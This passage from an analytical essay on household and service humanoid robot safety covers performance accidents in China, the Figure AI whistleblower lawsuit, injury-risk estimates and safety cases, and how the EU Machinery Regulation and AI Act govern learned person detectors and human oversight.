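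It is not known whether an operator or a stored routine triggered the kick, or whether anyone was holding a stop button. The mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to a Shanghai Daily report quoted by NDTV, but even a quick press of a stop button would probably not have helped once the kick began. A foot moving at 2 meters per second, a modest speed for a kick, travels 2 meters during a one-second reaction. Staff could have stopped the show earlier, while the robot was only punching, or refused to start it until the children had moved back.

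A similar but better documented accident happened on November 12, 2025, at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, where staff were controlling the robot. A kindergarten class was standing around the robot, a Unitree humanoid. The mother of a five-year-old girl watched the museum's recording and described it to the business newspaper Yicai (第一财经, *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元*, 2026). By her account, the robot approached, took two steps forward and raised its leg in a turn, kicking the girl, who had not moved. She lost four baby teeth and needed three stitches in her face.

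The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) reported in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) that the robot was still in rehearsal and the exhibit had not opened. Having an audience at a rehearsal is especially risky because neither the operator nor the routine has been proved reliable. The company running the museum reached a settlement with the family in August 2026 but did not disclose the terms.

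Other robots have hit people at shows without any reported mistake by an operator. 中国新闻周刊 reports that in February 2026 a humanoid in a Chengdu shopping mall left its planned path and knocked down an elderly person, again with no physical barrier. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a dancing robot that hit a child in the face and continued its routine. In either case, a barrier placed beyond the robot's reach would have protected people if it were strong enough to stop a robot that left its path.

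A manager at another Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that only four trained employees may operate its robots. Each show has an operator and a safety attendant, who clear the crowd before any large movement. Fast, sweeping movements are forbidden while a robot is interacting with children. These rules are sensible because people make the safety decisions before the robot moves. But the manager said the industry has no common standard for safe distances or operator training, so each park sets its own.

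### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human oversight say that a person who approves things all day stops reading them, and then gets the blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest an automated system may take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and its maker.

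The accident in Xiangyang partly fits this description. The museum blamed the operator's judgment, which was poor. But the operator was still in training, according to 中国新闻周刊, and the family repeatedly asked for proof of qualifications or training and received none. Somebody had also decided to let a trainee rehearse the robot's kicks with a kindergarten class standing around it. Blaming only the operator ignores that decision, which would have been much easier to get right than the operator's.

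An accident with NEO could lead to the same kind of blame. If the robot hurt a guest during a remote session, the log would show a named employee at the controls and an owner who had approved the session, though neither chose the robot's top speed or its automatic stop. To be fair, investigators would have to establish what the operator could see, and for how long. If the guest was visible for only half a second before contact, no operator could have reacted in time.

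One reply to the objection is that companies should ask people for fewer approvals. Suppose a household robot sends its owner 40 approval requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The owner would see a dangerous request about every 25 days, after nearly 1,000 harmless ones, and would probably have stopped reading by then. If the software could safely settle 38 of the 40 itself, the owner would get two requests a day, and one in 50 would be dangerous. The owner would see the same number of dangerous requests, but they would be far easier to notice. This works only if the software doesn't settle any of the dangerous requests, so someone would have to check a sample of those it does settle.

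The remaining questions should also contain enough information for the owner to answer them. A bare "Continue?" encourages the owner to say yes without judging the action. The question could instead include a picture of the pill bottle, the place where NEO would put it, and a warning that a child is in the room.

Operators must also be free to refuse. An operator whose pay depends on finished chores, or who expects a refusal to anger the owner, has a reason to approve a doubtful chore. 1X could instead pay operators for their time and review refusals only to improve the robot. A company can check whether operators are really free to refuse by looking at how often they do. If they have approved 10,000 requests in a row, either the robot is asking for approval unnecessarily or the operators don't feel able to refuse.

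These replies are convincing for decisions that can wait, such as which objects NEO may handle or whether it should restart, but not when the robot's hand is already moving toward a child. More information or authority doesn't give the operator more time to react. A company can still provide a stop button, which may help when a robot is moving slowly or is about to start something it shouldn't. But the company should design the robot's speed, force limits and automatic stop on the assumption that nobody will press the button.

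## The Figure AI lawsuit: who may decide that a household robot is safe to release

In the United States, the maker of a household robot decides whether it is safe enough to sell or lease, because no agency approves such robots in advance. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous products, but mostly after people have bought them. A lawsuit against Figure, the company behind the Helix models, concerns a safety engineer who says he lost his job for objecting to how its executives were deciding whether its robot was safe enough to release.

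### What the former safety head alleges

Robert Gruendel sued Figure on November 21, 2025, in federal court in the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also claims the company had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

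Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes the complaint in more detail. Gruendel had worked in robot safety for more than 20 years, including at Amazon, and officially became Figure's principal robotic safety engineer on October 7, 2024. He alleges that the company then lacked safety procedures, risk assessments and a system for reporting incidents. His concerns grew in 2025, when Figure turned from factories toward homes. Figure disputes his account, and his main technical allegations would show different things if they were true:

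| Gruendel's allegation | What it would show if true |
|---|---|
| In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot hit with more than 20 times the force at which pain starts, and enough to fracture an adult's skull | How severe an injury could be |
| A malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee | That hard blows also happened outside tests, near people |
| A robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head | That people stood too close to unpredictable movements |
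| Employees worked near robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops | That little protected people if a robot malfunctioned |
| Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance | That protection was getting weaker |

Reports disagree about the depth of the gash in the refrigerator. Mike Kalil and Notebookcheck give a quarter of an inch (6 millimeters), while Robotics and Automation News, citing Futurism, gives three-quarters of an inch (19 millimeters). The smaller number is probably right, since it appears in the most detailed account. It is hard to estimate the force on a skull from either depth, because a refrigerator door is usually a thin steel sheet over foam. The allegation that an employee was standing next to the refrigerator is more important than the depth of the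 gash.

The claim about the emergency stop is harder to judge. A robot with good automatic protection could be reasonably safe while engineers were still certifying its backup button. But if employees were working beside the robots without barriers, that button may have been much of their protection.

Gruendel also alleges that he wrote a detailed safety roadmap, which executives presented to investors and then weakened. Accounts differ on when they weakened it. Robotics and Automation News reports that executives allegedly "gutted" the plan to speed up deployment and secure funding, while Mike Kalil writes that they allegedly scaled it back after the funding round closed. The second version is the basis for an accusation that Figure defrauded its investors. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*).

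Figure dismissed Gruendel on September 2, 2025. He says the company gave a "change in business direction" as the reason. By his account, a review had praised his "continued growth and impact" five weeks earlier, and he had recently received a raise.

### Figure's answer and what the court can decide

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Figure had not filed a response when Mike Kalil wrote his account, so nearly all the published detail comes from Gruendel's side.

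Gruendel's LinkedIn post of June 30, 2025 may help Figure, because he wrote that the company's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first. But the post was about batteries, and employees seldom criticize their employer in public, so it is weak evidence about the robot's arms. Figure's two explanations for the dismissal may also be compatible, since companies often give a departing employee a gentler reason than the real one. But if poor performance was the reason, Figure will have to explain the July review.

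DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note, sets out the three legal grounds, all under California law:

- Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code bars retaliation against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.
- Section 98.6 protects complaints about working conditions. If a dismissal follows within 90 days of the complaint, the law presumes retaliation, though the employer can rebut this.
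- A court-made rule lets employees sue if a company fires them for upholding an important public interest, such as workplace safety.

None of these requires Gruendel to prove that the robot was too dangerous to release. He could win if he reasonably believed that Figure was breaking the law and Figure fired him for reporting it, even if the robot later turned out to be safe, and he could lose if Figure had an unrelated reason to dismiss him, even if every impact test was as bad as he says. A verdict would therefore be poor evidence of whether the robot is safe to use in a home.

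No claim in the case had been tested at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure introduced Figure 03, the successor to Figure 02, in October 2025, with soft materials on the outside. In September 2026 it melted down most of its Figure 02 robots to protect details of their design. Test results for Figure 02 are now mainly evidence of how the company handled a warning, and Figure 03 needs its own tests.

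### From an impact test to a risk estimate

In an impact test, an engineer makes the robot's hand, arm or foot hit a measuring device at a known speed. The device may be the kind integrators use to check contact limits, or a dummy head with sensors that record its acceleration. The main results are the highest force, how long the force lasts and the area it acts on. These depend on the robot's speed, posture and padding, and on whether the head is free to move or trapped against a wall.

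A result such as "20 times the pain threshold" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions and which threshold was used. Twenty times ISO's limit for the chest is 2,800 newtons for sustained contact but 5,600 for a brief blow. The engineer may also have commanded the hardest blow the motors can deliver, which is a sensible way to find the worst case. An alarming result from such a test can be a sign that a company is testing properly, if the company acts on it.

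The formula used for the bracket arm, in which force is proportional to speed, shows what acting on it could involve. A hand that hits with 20 times the threshold force at 5 meters per second would have to slow to 0.25 meters per second to reach the threshold. If the hand hits with twice the force that fractures a skull, halving its speed would only reduce the blow to the fracture force, which is still far too high. The model is only a rough guide to blows that break bone.

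A force that can fracture a skull is a hazard. To estimate the risk, an engineer also has to know how often the robot might deliver such a blow and how likely it is to hit someone. Suppose that:

1. A fault causes a full-force swing once in 10,000 hours.
2. Someone is within reach 5% of the time.
3. One in ten swings at a person within reach hits the head.

The robot would then hit someone's head at full force once in 2 million hours. Mike Kalil reports that Figure aims to ship more than 100,000 robots in four years. If 100,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, there would be about 100 such blows a year. A speed limiter that works independently of the fault and fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed would reduce the expected number to one in ten years without weakening the motors.

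The alleged refrigerator punch is better evidence than the impact tests of how often the fault occurs, because it would be an example of the fault itself. If a company records how long its robots run, even one such event allows a first estimate of the rate. The alleged lack of an incident-reporting system matters so much because, without one, a company may not know how often its robots malfunction, even if it has measured how hard they can hit.

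### What a home adds

ISO's industrial robot standard excludes consumer products, so the closest match for household robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers three types: mobile servants, which fetch and carry things; physical assistants, which support a person's movements; and person carriers. It allows for physical contact with untrained people, and the hazards it lists include falls, collisions and wrong decisions by the robot's software. ISO has been revising it under the broader title *Safety requirements for service robots*.

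ISO 13482 is a good list of hazards for a maker to work through, but it can't include the numbers for a particular robot and home. In the example above, suppose a toddler likes to follow the robot around. Someone is now within reach half the time, and because the toddler's head is level with the robot's hands, half the swings hit it. Full-force blows to the head become 50 times as frequent, at one in 40,000 hours for each robot, even though the robot hasn't changed.

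Pets are another difficulty, because a cat can run between a walking robot's feet faster than the robot can step aside, and a detector trained only on people might ignore it. Even a light robot is dangerous on stairs. A 30-kilogram robot like 1X's NEO releases about 740 joules if it falls down a flight of stairs 2.5 meters high, more than the 560 joules the much heavier Digit releases when it topples over on a level floor. Clutter also changes daily, so a hallway that was clear during setup may have a schoolbag in it by the afternoon.

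A home usually has no integrator to look for these problems, so the maker could send a technician, which is expensive but effective, or program the robot to map the home and not start near an open staircase. A checklist for the owner is the cheapest option and probably the weakest, because the owner has no training and wants to see the robot work.

### A safety case for one robot and one kind of home

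A sound decision to release a robot would rest on a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Take an imaginary household humanoid that carries laundry and tidies up. Its maker might make this claim:

*With software version 5.1, the robot will cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours while carrying laundry and soft objects in single-story homes with no children or pets.*

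The claim is narrow on purpose. "The robot is safe for homes" would be impossible to test, whereas a reviewer can check each part of this one. As with Digit, showing this from operating hours alone would take about 3 million hours without a serious injury. The maker therefore needs an argument about how injuries could happen and what prevents each of them:

| Argument | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
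| A blow from the robot will not seriously injure an adult | Impact tests with every limb at its highest permitted speed, and tests in which engineers deliberately make the speed limiter fail | Nobody raises the speed limit, and the robot carries only soft objects |
| The robot will rarely fall, and will sit down before its power runs out | Fall tests on rugs, thresholds and wet floors | One floor, with no steps |
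| The robot slows down before a person comes within reach | Tests of the person detector and of the whole robot | Enough light, and the same detector version |
| The robot refuses tasks outside its approved list | Tests with dangerous and ambiguous instructions | The owner cannot extend the list |

The third row is the hardest to support, because the person detector is a neural network. Researchers at the University of York published a method for such components in 2021, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each of which produces evidence for the safety case. For the detector, they might look like this:

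1. **Scope.** Engineers state what the robot needs from the detector. Here, the hand must slow from 1.0 to 0.25 meters per second before a person comes within reach.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something measurable, such as detecting 99.9% of people at 2 meters within 0.2 seconds, including people who are sitting, lying down or partly hidden.
3. **Data.** They show that the training and test images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Thousands of pictures of adults standing in bright kitchens would not be enough.
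4. **Learning.** They record how they chose and trained the model, and why they rejected the alternatives.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on data that its developers have not seen. Showing a detection rate of 99.9% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.
6. **Deployment.** They test the detector on the complete robot and monitor whether the assumptions still hold in use.

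The 3,000 encounters have to be repeated for each group of people who could be harder to detect. A detector that finds every standing adult but misses one in ten people lying on the floor could still have an excellent average detection rate. The claim excludes children because they would need separate detector tests and different impact limits.

AMLAS organizes the evidence but does not determine how much is enough. The maker could avoid much of the work by always keeping the hand at 0.25 meters per second. The robot would then rely far less on the detector, but every arm movement would take four times as long. Executives will be tempted to choose the faster robot and accept weaker evidence for the detector, so the person who promised a launch date should not approve the safety case.

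### Who approves the release

The engineers who build the robot should write most of the safety case, since they know best how it can fail. But they have spent years trying to make the robot work and may overlook reasons it doesn't. A reviewer should try to refute the safety case, for example by asking what happens if a visitor brings a baby or the owner gives the robot a pair of scissors to carry.

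A reviewer's independence from the launch schedule depends on pay, reporting lines and power. If the reviewer's bonus is tied to shipping by Christmas, or the head of engineering can overrule the reviewer without giving written reasons, the review is only nominally independent. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 already requires more independence as the possible harm grows, from a separate person to a separate department or organization.

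Gruendel's allegations illustrate the problem, whether or not he can prove them. He claims that leaders blocked measures to reduce risk because the measures would make the robot look less impressive to investors. According to DDG, he also alleges that Figure removed the safety feature without approval from its safety staff. At a company with an independent reviewer, an engineer could still argue that a part was ugly, but removing it would reopen the safety case. Someone with no stake in the robot's appearance would then decide whether to allow the removal.

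One objection is that a safety department with a veto can block everything, since it gets the blame for an injury but no credit for a useful product. This objection has some force, because a robot that helps a disabled person live at home could do a great deal of good, and a reviewer who always asks for one more test would prevent that. A sensible remedy is to agree on the safety claim and the required evidence before testing begins, so that the reviewer can't keep adding requirements and executives can't drop them as the launch date approaches. If they still disagree, the board should decide and record its reasons.

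An outside reviewer is harder to fire than an employee but usually knows less about the machine and may depend on the maker for future work. For a household robot, the best arrangement is probably an internal safety team with access to all the test data and an outside body that checks its conclusions. European machinery law addresses when the outside check should be mandatory.

Approval should also lapse when the conditions it was based on change. New network weights, a stronger hand, a second type of home or a near miss would each require a new review of the relevant part of the safety case. If a robot punched a refrigerator beside someone, as Gruendel alleges, the maker should stop similar robots until it knows why, because the punch would contradict the argument that the speed limiter prevents dangerous blows.

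### The argument for releasing early

Robot makers can reply that some evidence can come only from real homes, because laboratories don't fully reproduce a family's mess. A company that waits for complete evidence would therefore never release a robot. In September 2026, Figure said that robots running Helix 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56%, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were not in their training data. On this view, the 183 failures are valuable because engineers would probably not have anticipated all of them by testing in a mock kitchen.

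I find this a convincing argument for small trials, but it does not justify general sale. Figure's result measures how often the robot finished a task, and Modern Robotics notes that nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations. Even if no one was hurt in the 420 trials, the true injury rate could be as high as 0.7% per task, by the same calculation as for Digit's operating hours. At that rate, a household robot doing ten tasks a day would injure someone about once every two weeks.

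A longer trial would help more. If 30 robots each worked four hours a day for 180 days, they would run for 21,600 hours in total. A problem that occurs on average once in 7,200 hours would have a 95% chance of showing up at least once. The trial would be likely to find fairly common faults, such as tripping over rugs or mistaking a sleeping dog for a cushion, but it would be far too short to show that serious injuries are rarer than one per million hours.

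An early release can therefore be reasonable if the safety case is adequate for the trial. The maker could limit the robot's speed, send a trained attendant at first, choose homes without children, and decide in advance which events would end the trial. It should also count near misses, which are much more common than injuries and so provide evidence sooner. Adults in the home can agree to the remaining risk, but a visiting neighbor's child cannot, so the robot should sit down before anyone opens the door.

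Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, has said that consumer sales will begin only after the company has proved its robots safe and reliable, and that customers will probably lease them. Leasing would make it easier for Figure to take back a dangerous model. His promise would be more useful if Figure also published what it will accept as proof and who, other than its executives, will judge it.

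## European Union law: the Machinery Regulation after the 2026 amendment

In the European Union, as in the United States, the maker usually decides whether a robot is ready for sale. But to sell in the European Union, the maker must first show that the robot meets binding safety requirements. This procedure, called conformity assessment, ends with the maker signing a declaration and attaching the CE mark. For a few categories of machine, an outside body must take part. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets these rules from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

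Suppose a warehouse in Germany buys a newly built wheeled robot in February 2027. The robot carries bins along aisles where people walk, and a neural network in its camera system makes it stop when someone comes near. The maker trained the network before delivery, and the network changes only when the maker sends an update.

### What the robot must be able to do

Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements. Three of them apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy:

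- The robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on how its safety software reaches decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- People must be able to correct the robot at any time to keep it safe.

It is unclear whether a network that has stopped learning counts as self-evolving, and the answer also affects who has to assess the robot. If these rules apply, the first means the maker has to define the robot's task in advance, even if the robot accepts spoken instructions.

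Under a further rule that covers every machine, the maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. A site manager who wants the robot to stop 0.3 meters from people instead of 0.5 should therefore find that setting locked.

The robot must also keep a log, covering five years, of interventions and new versions of its safety software. Eighteen months after an accident, an investigator can still see from the log which version was running, but the maker may have deleted the data on what the software decided.

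The Regulation doesn't specify what the decision data must contain. A detector that makes 20 decisions a second, 16 hours a day and 300 days a year makes about 346 million a year. At 100 bytes each, a list of distances and confidence scores would need about 35 gigabytes a year, which is easy to store. Adding a 100-kilobyte image to each decision would raise that to about 35 terabytes per robot. But without images, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the network missed a person. A sensible compromise is to keep the images from just before every stop, fault or collision. The records exist only to show national authorities, when they ask with good reason, that the robot complies, and the rule gives an injured worker no right to see them.

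The maker must protect against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to software and data, by identifying and protecting everything critical to safety. The robot must be able to show which safety-relevant software it is running and must collect evidence of any change. This should include the detector's weights and settings. It is less clear whether it includes the motion policy's weights, because that depends on whether the robot needs them to operate safely.

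The Regulation leaves limits on contact force to technical standards, such as those for robot arms. It requires the maker to prevent dangerous contact and the psychological stress of working near the machine, and to take into account whether people interact with the machine or only share a space with it. Where relevant, a self-evolving robot must also communicate what it is about to do in a way that operators understand.

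An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could make its operation dangerous. The risk assessment may require both. Agility faces the same choice with Digit. The warehouse robot has no enclosure, so its compliance depends heavily on a neural network.

### What a supervisor may do

The Regulation gives a remote supervisor a narrow role. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a "supervisory function", which the European Union defines as remote surveillance that is not permanent. This function lets the supervisor stop the robot, start it or send it to a safe position. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the robot's movements and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working. The robot must perform its safety functions by itself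 even when carrying out a supervisor's command.

Read literally, the condition about seeing the area also applies to the stop command, which would be dangerous if the camera picture failed. The maker can avoid this by having the robot stop by itself when the picture is lost. That also fits another rule, that the robot may operate only when the supervisory function is active.

None of this requires anyone to watch the robot constantly. Annex III directs makers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is good advice given how many faults people missed in the flight-task experiment. The robot may resume by itself after stopping for a person if this doesn't create a hazard. Because nobody has to check before each restart, the maker has to show that the detector can identify when the aisle is clear.

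An operator who steers a robot through a chore, as 1X's operators do with NEO, is doing more than supervising it. The robot then comes under the rules for remote-controlled machinery, so it must stop automatically if the operator loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

NEO may fall outside the Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. The preamble gives washing machines as an example. A walking humanoid presents very different hazards from a washing machine, but it also does laundry at home and has a radio connection. If an authority classed it as an appliance, the Regulation's requirements on supervision and detecting people would not apply. The Regulation also excludes equipment made specifically for amusement parks, but a general-purpose humanoid hired for a show would probably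 not qualify for that exclusion.

### Who assesses the person detector

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, outside assessment is compulsory for the six categories listed in Part A of Annex I. Four are conventional products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behavior that ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the outside assessment covers only the built-in system.

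The outside assessor is a notified body, an organization that a member state has authorized for this work. It can examine a sample of the product, approve the maker's quality system or check each unit individually. The rules are looser for detectors that are not self-evolving:

| Person detector | Sold separately as a safety component | Built into the robot by its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evolving | A notified body must take part | A notified body must assess the detector |
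| Not self-evolving | The maker may assess it alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements | The maker assesses it alone |

The bottom row follows from Part B of Annex I, which lists devices that detect people but has no separate entry for detectors built into a machine. A warehouse robot is not on either list, so its maker assesses it internally. The same network could therefore be subject to stricter rules when sold separately than when built into a robot, even though it would protect the same people. If a notified body has already assessed a separately sold detector, building it into a robot doesn't require the robot maker to have it certified again.

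### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The weights of the warehouse robot's detector stay fixed between updates. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and the two possible readings lead to opposite results for this robot.

On the narrow reading, only a system that keeps learning during use counts as self-evolving. The preamble supports this reading because it excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from compulsory outside assessment, and a frozen network can't learn. So does the wording of Annex I, which covers self-evolving behavior "using machine learning approaches". If every trained network were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would add almost nothing.

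Intertek (2025), a certification company, reads the Regulation more broadly, arguing that what a system can do matters, and not only when it learns. The Regulation could then cover networks that learned their behavior before delivery. The preamble also supports this reading. It lists the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network can have all four. The exclusion is also for software that people have programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which poorly describes a network that learned from millions of images.

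The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, though the broad one fits the reasons for the rule. Intertek sells certification services and would profit from a broad reading, but that does not make its argument wrong.

Whether a network keeps learning after it is tested affects safety. Test results for a frozen network remain valid until the next update, at least in the conditions the testers covered, while a network that keeps learning can become worse the day after a test. But a frozen detector can also miss people, and it will repeat the error until an update corrects it.

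The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty. Intertek notes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems no longer learn once deployed, and a careful engineer would be especially reluctant to let a safety function change itself at a customer's site. Under this reading, most learned person detectors built into robots would not require outside assessment.

Official guidance could help, but IBF Solutions reported in 2026 that the Commission had released only draft chapters of its guide to the Regulation. These chapters explain the requirements in Annex III and could still change. The Commission can also amend Annex I. It could add learned safety functions to Part A if they present a serious risk and existing methods of assessing that risk are uncertain. This would be better than stretching the meaning of "self-evolving", because a manufacturer could then tell from the list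 whether it needs a notified body.

### Updates and changes by the customer

After the robot arrives, both the maker and the warehouse may change it. Under the Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make further protection necessary, either a guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Here is how this might apply to the warehouse robot:

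| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sends a planned update to the detector | No | The maker foresaw the update and had to consider it in the original risk assessment |
| The warehouse raises the top speed and connects an extra laser scanner to the safety controller | Yes | The speed increases the risk, and the scanner changes the safety control system |
| The warehouse installs another company's motion policy, and the existing protection is sufficient | Probably not | The new paths may add risk, but they require no new protective device |
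| The warehouse fits a tall rack that needs a counterweight | Yes | The robot needs an additional measure to keep it from tipping over |

A company that makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer for the part the modification affects. It has to repeat the conformity assessment and declare on its own responsibility that the robot complies. A warehouse manager should know this before approving extra speed for a robot. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt, which reasonably spares them the paperwork but leaves their visitors without the protection of a new assessment.

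The third row shows a weakness in the definition. A new motion policy can change every path the robot takes without counting as a substantial modification, because the definition depends on what extra protection the change requires. The warehouse should still repeat its site tests.

Planned updates also leave a gap. A maker that announces at the outset that it will "improve movement over time" could claim to have foreseen almost any change. An authority should ask which changes the maker actually examined in its risk assessment. An update that makes the robot carry bins above head height needs its own analysis, even if the maker always intended to send updates.

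### From two laws to one

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the makers of high-risk systems. These include any AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, if the product requires outside conformity assessment. The duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, but for products covered by the laws in Section B, lawmakers have to write equivalent duties into the product laws.

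The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. For high-risk AI in machinery, the classification rule, a new article on tests in real-world conditions and some final provisions still apply directly, but most of the other duties don't. The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on:

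- risk management, training data and technical documentation
- logging, transparency and human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents

These additions must apply by August 2, 2028. A robot sold in February 2027 will come under the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before the new AI requirements apply. The existing requirements cover its person detection, records, software protection and restarts. Its maker must also correct, withdraw or recall it if it doesn't comply, and tell the authorities immediately if it presents a risk.

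In this period, the law will have few specific rules on training data. A maker could use a well-tested detector to meet the general duty to prevent dangerous contact, but Annex III doesn't require it to check whether the detector's training images include people who are kneeling or using a wheelchair. Standards could give more detail. Until standards for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a maker can use those written for the AI Act to show that it meets the corresponding machinery requirements. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation, but that the Regulation's safety requirements would still apply in full.

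The dispute over frozen networks affects the 2028 requirements too. If the robot's built-in detector isn't self-evolving, it doesn't need outside assessment, so it probably isn't high-risk and those requirements may never apply to it. The position is less clear for a detector sold separately. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union explains that a maker may be able to use harmonised standards to assess a product without an outside body, even if the product contains high-risk AI. A detector may therefore be high-risk even if its maker can assess it this way.

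### A motion policy sold as a productivity feature

The amendment also changed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it is used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, efficiency or performance. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Suppose the maker offers an optional motion policy that moves 15% more bins an hour. The brochure mentions only productivity, which suggests that Article 6(1a) applies. To apply Article 6(1b), an engineer has to ask what would happen if the policy sent the robot toward a person at full speed:

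- If a separate detector and speed limiter would stop the robot in time, the failure costs only a few seconds. The policy is probably not a safety component, provided that this protection also covers its other dangerous errors, such as dropping a bin from a high shelf.
- If nothing else would stop the robot, the policy is a safety component, whatever the brochure says.
- If the robot walks and the same network keeps it upright, a failure could make it fall on someone. A scanner can't prevent that, so the policy is a safety component.

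Because detectors and speed limiters sometimes fail, an error by the policy always adds some danger. If any added danger were enough to rule out Article 6(1a), hardly any software that moves a robot near people could benefit from it. A more workable test is whether the remaining protection is reliable enough without the policy's help. The maker should have to answer that in writing, with test results, before it relies on the word "productivity".

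Even the most dangerous motion policy could count as a safety component and still avoid the duties for high-risk AI, because those duties apply only if the product also needs outside assessment. Part A of the Machinery Regulation's list covers learned systems that provide protection, and a policy that only chooses paths doesn't do that. A balancing network that keeps a walking robot upright during a protective stop is easier to classify as part of a safety function, but it would still have to be self-evolving to fall under Part A.

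### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much
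- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each movement in advance. Lawmakers wrote prior approval into the article where they wanted it, as with remote biometric identification (for example, recognizing faces in a crowd). At least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is usually time for that check, but the warehouse robot can't wait for a person to approve its movements.

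For this robot, effective oversight could mean a trained supervisor who knows that the detector performs worse in dim light, can take the robot out of service, and receives an alert when it behaves strangely. The reference to a safe state is also useful for walking robots, since a stop button that makes the robot fall over would not put it in a safe state.

Some of Article 14 is difficult to apply to movement, because a person can disregard a recommendation but can't reverse a blow that has already landed. The Commission will have to adapt the article when it writes the machinery requirements, perhaps by separating decisions that can wait for a person, such as approving a new task, from those that only an automatic system can make in time.

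The amendment may also weaken the customer's duty to provide competent oversight. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That article no longer applies directly to machinery, and it isn't among those the Commission has to reflect. The Machinery Regulation lets member states set their own rules to protect workers who use machines, so national law could fill the gap. Without such a law, a warehouse could assign oversight to an untrained temporary worker, even if the maker had designed a good oversight screen.

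### Arguments about the amendment

The Parliament and the Council, which adopted the amendment, argue that applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to machinery could create overlaps, and that the sector needs rules suited to it. They also promise a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. According to EUROGIP, a French organization that follows workplace risks in Europe, manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine.

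This benefit is smaller than it sounds, because many manufacturers would have gone through a single procedure anyway. The AI Act already lets makers of products in Section A include its requirements in the assessment under the product law. The amendment mainly saves them from reconciling two sets of rules. That should help small companies most, and the preamble to the Machinery Regulation estimates that 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized.

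EUROGIP also cautions that the amendment's effectiveness will depend on what requirements the Commission writes and how well they fit machinery. Until the Commission has written them, a company designing a robot for sale in late 2028 can't know exactly which tests and records it will need. The amendment also doesn't settle whether robot models already on sale by then will get a grace period under the new machinery requirements.

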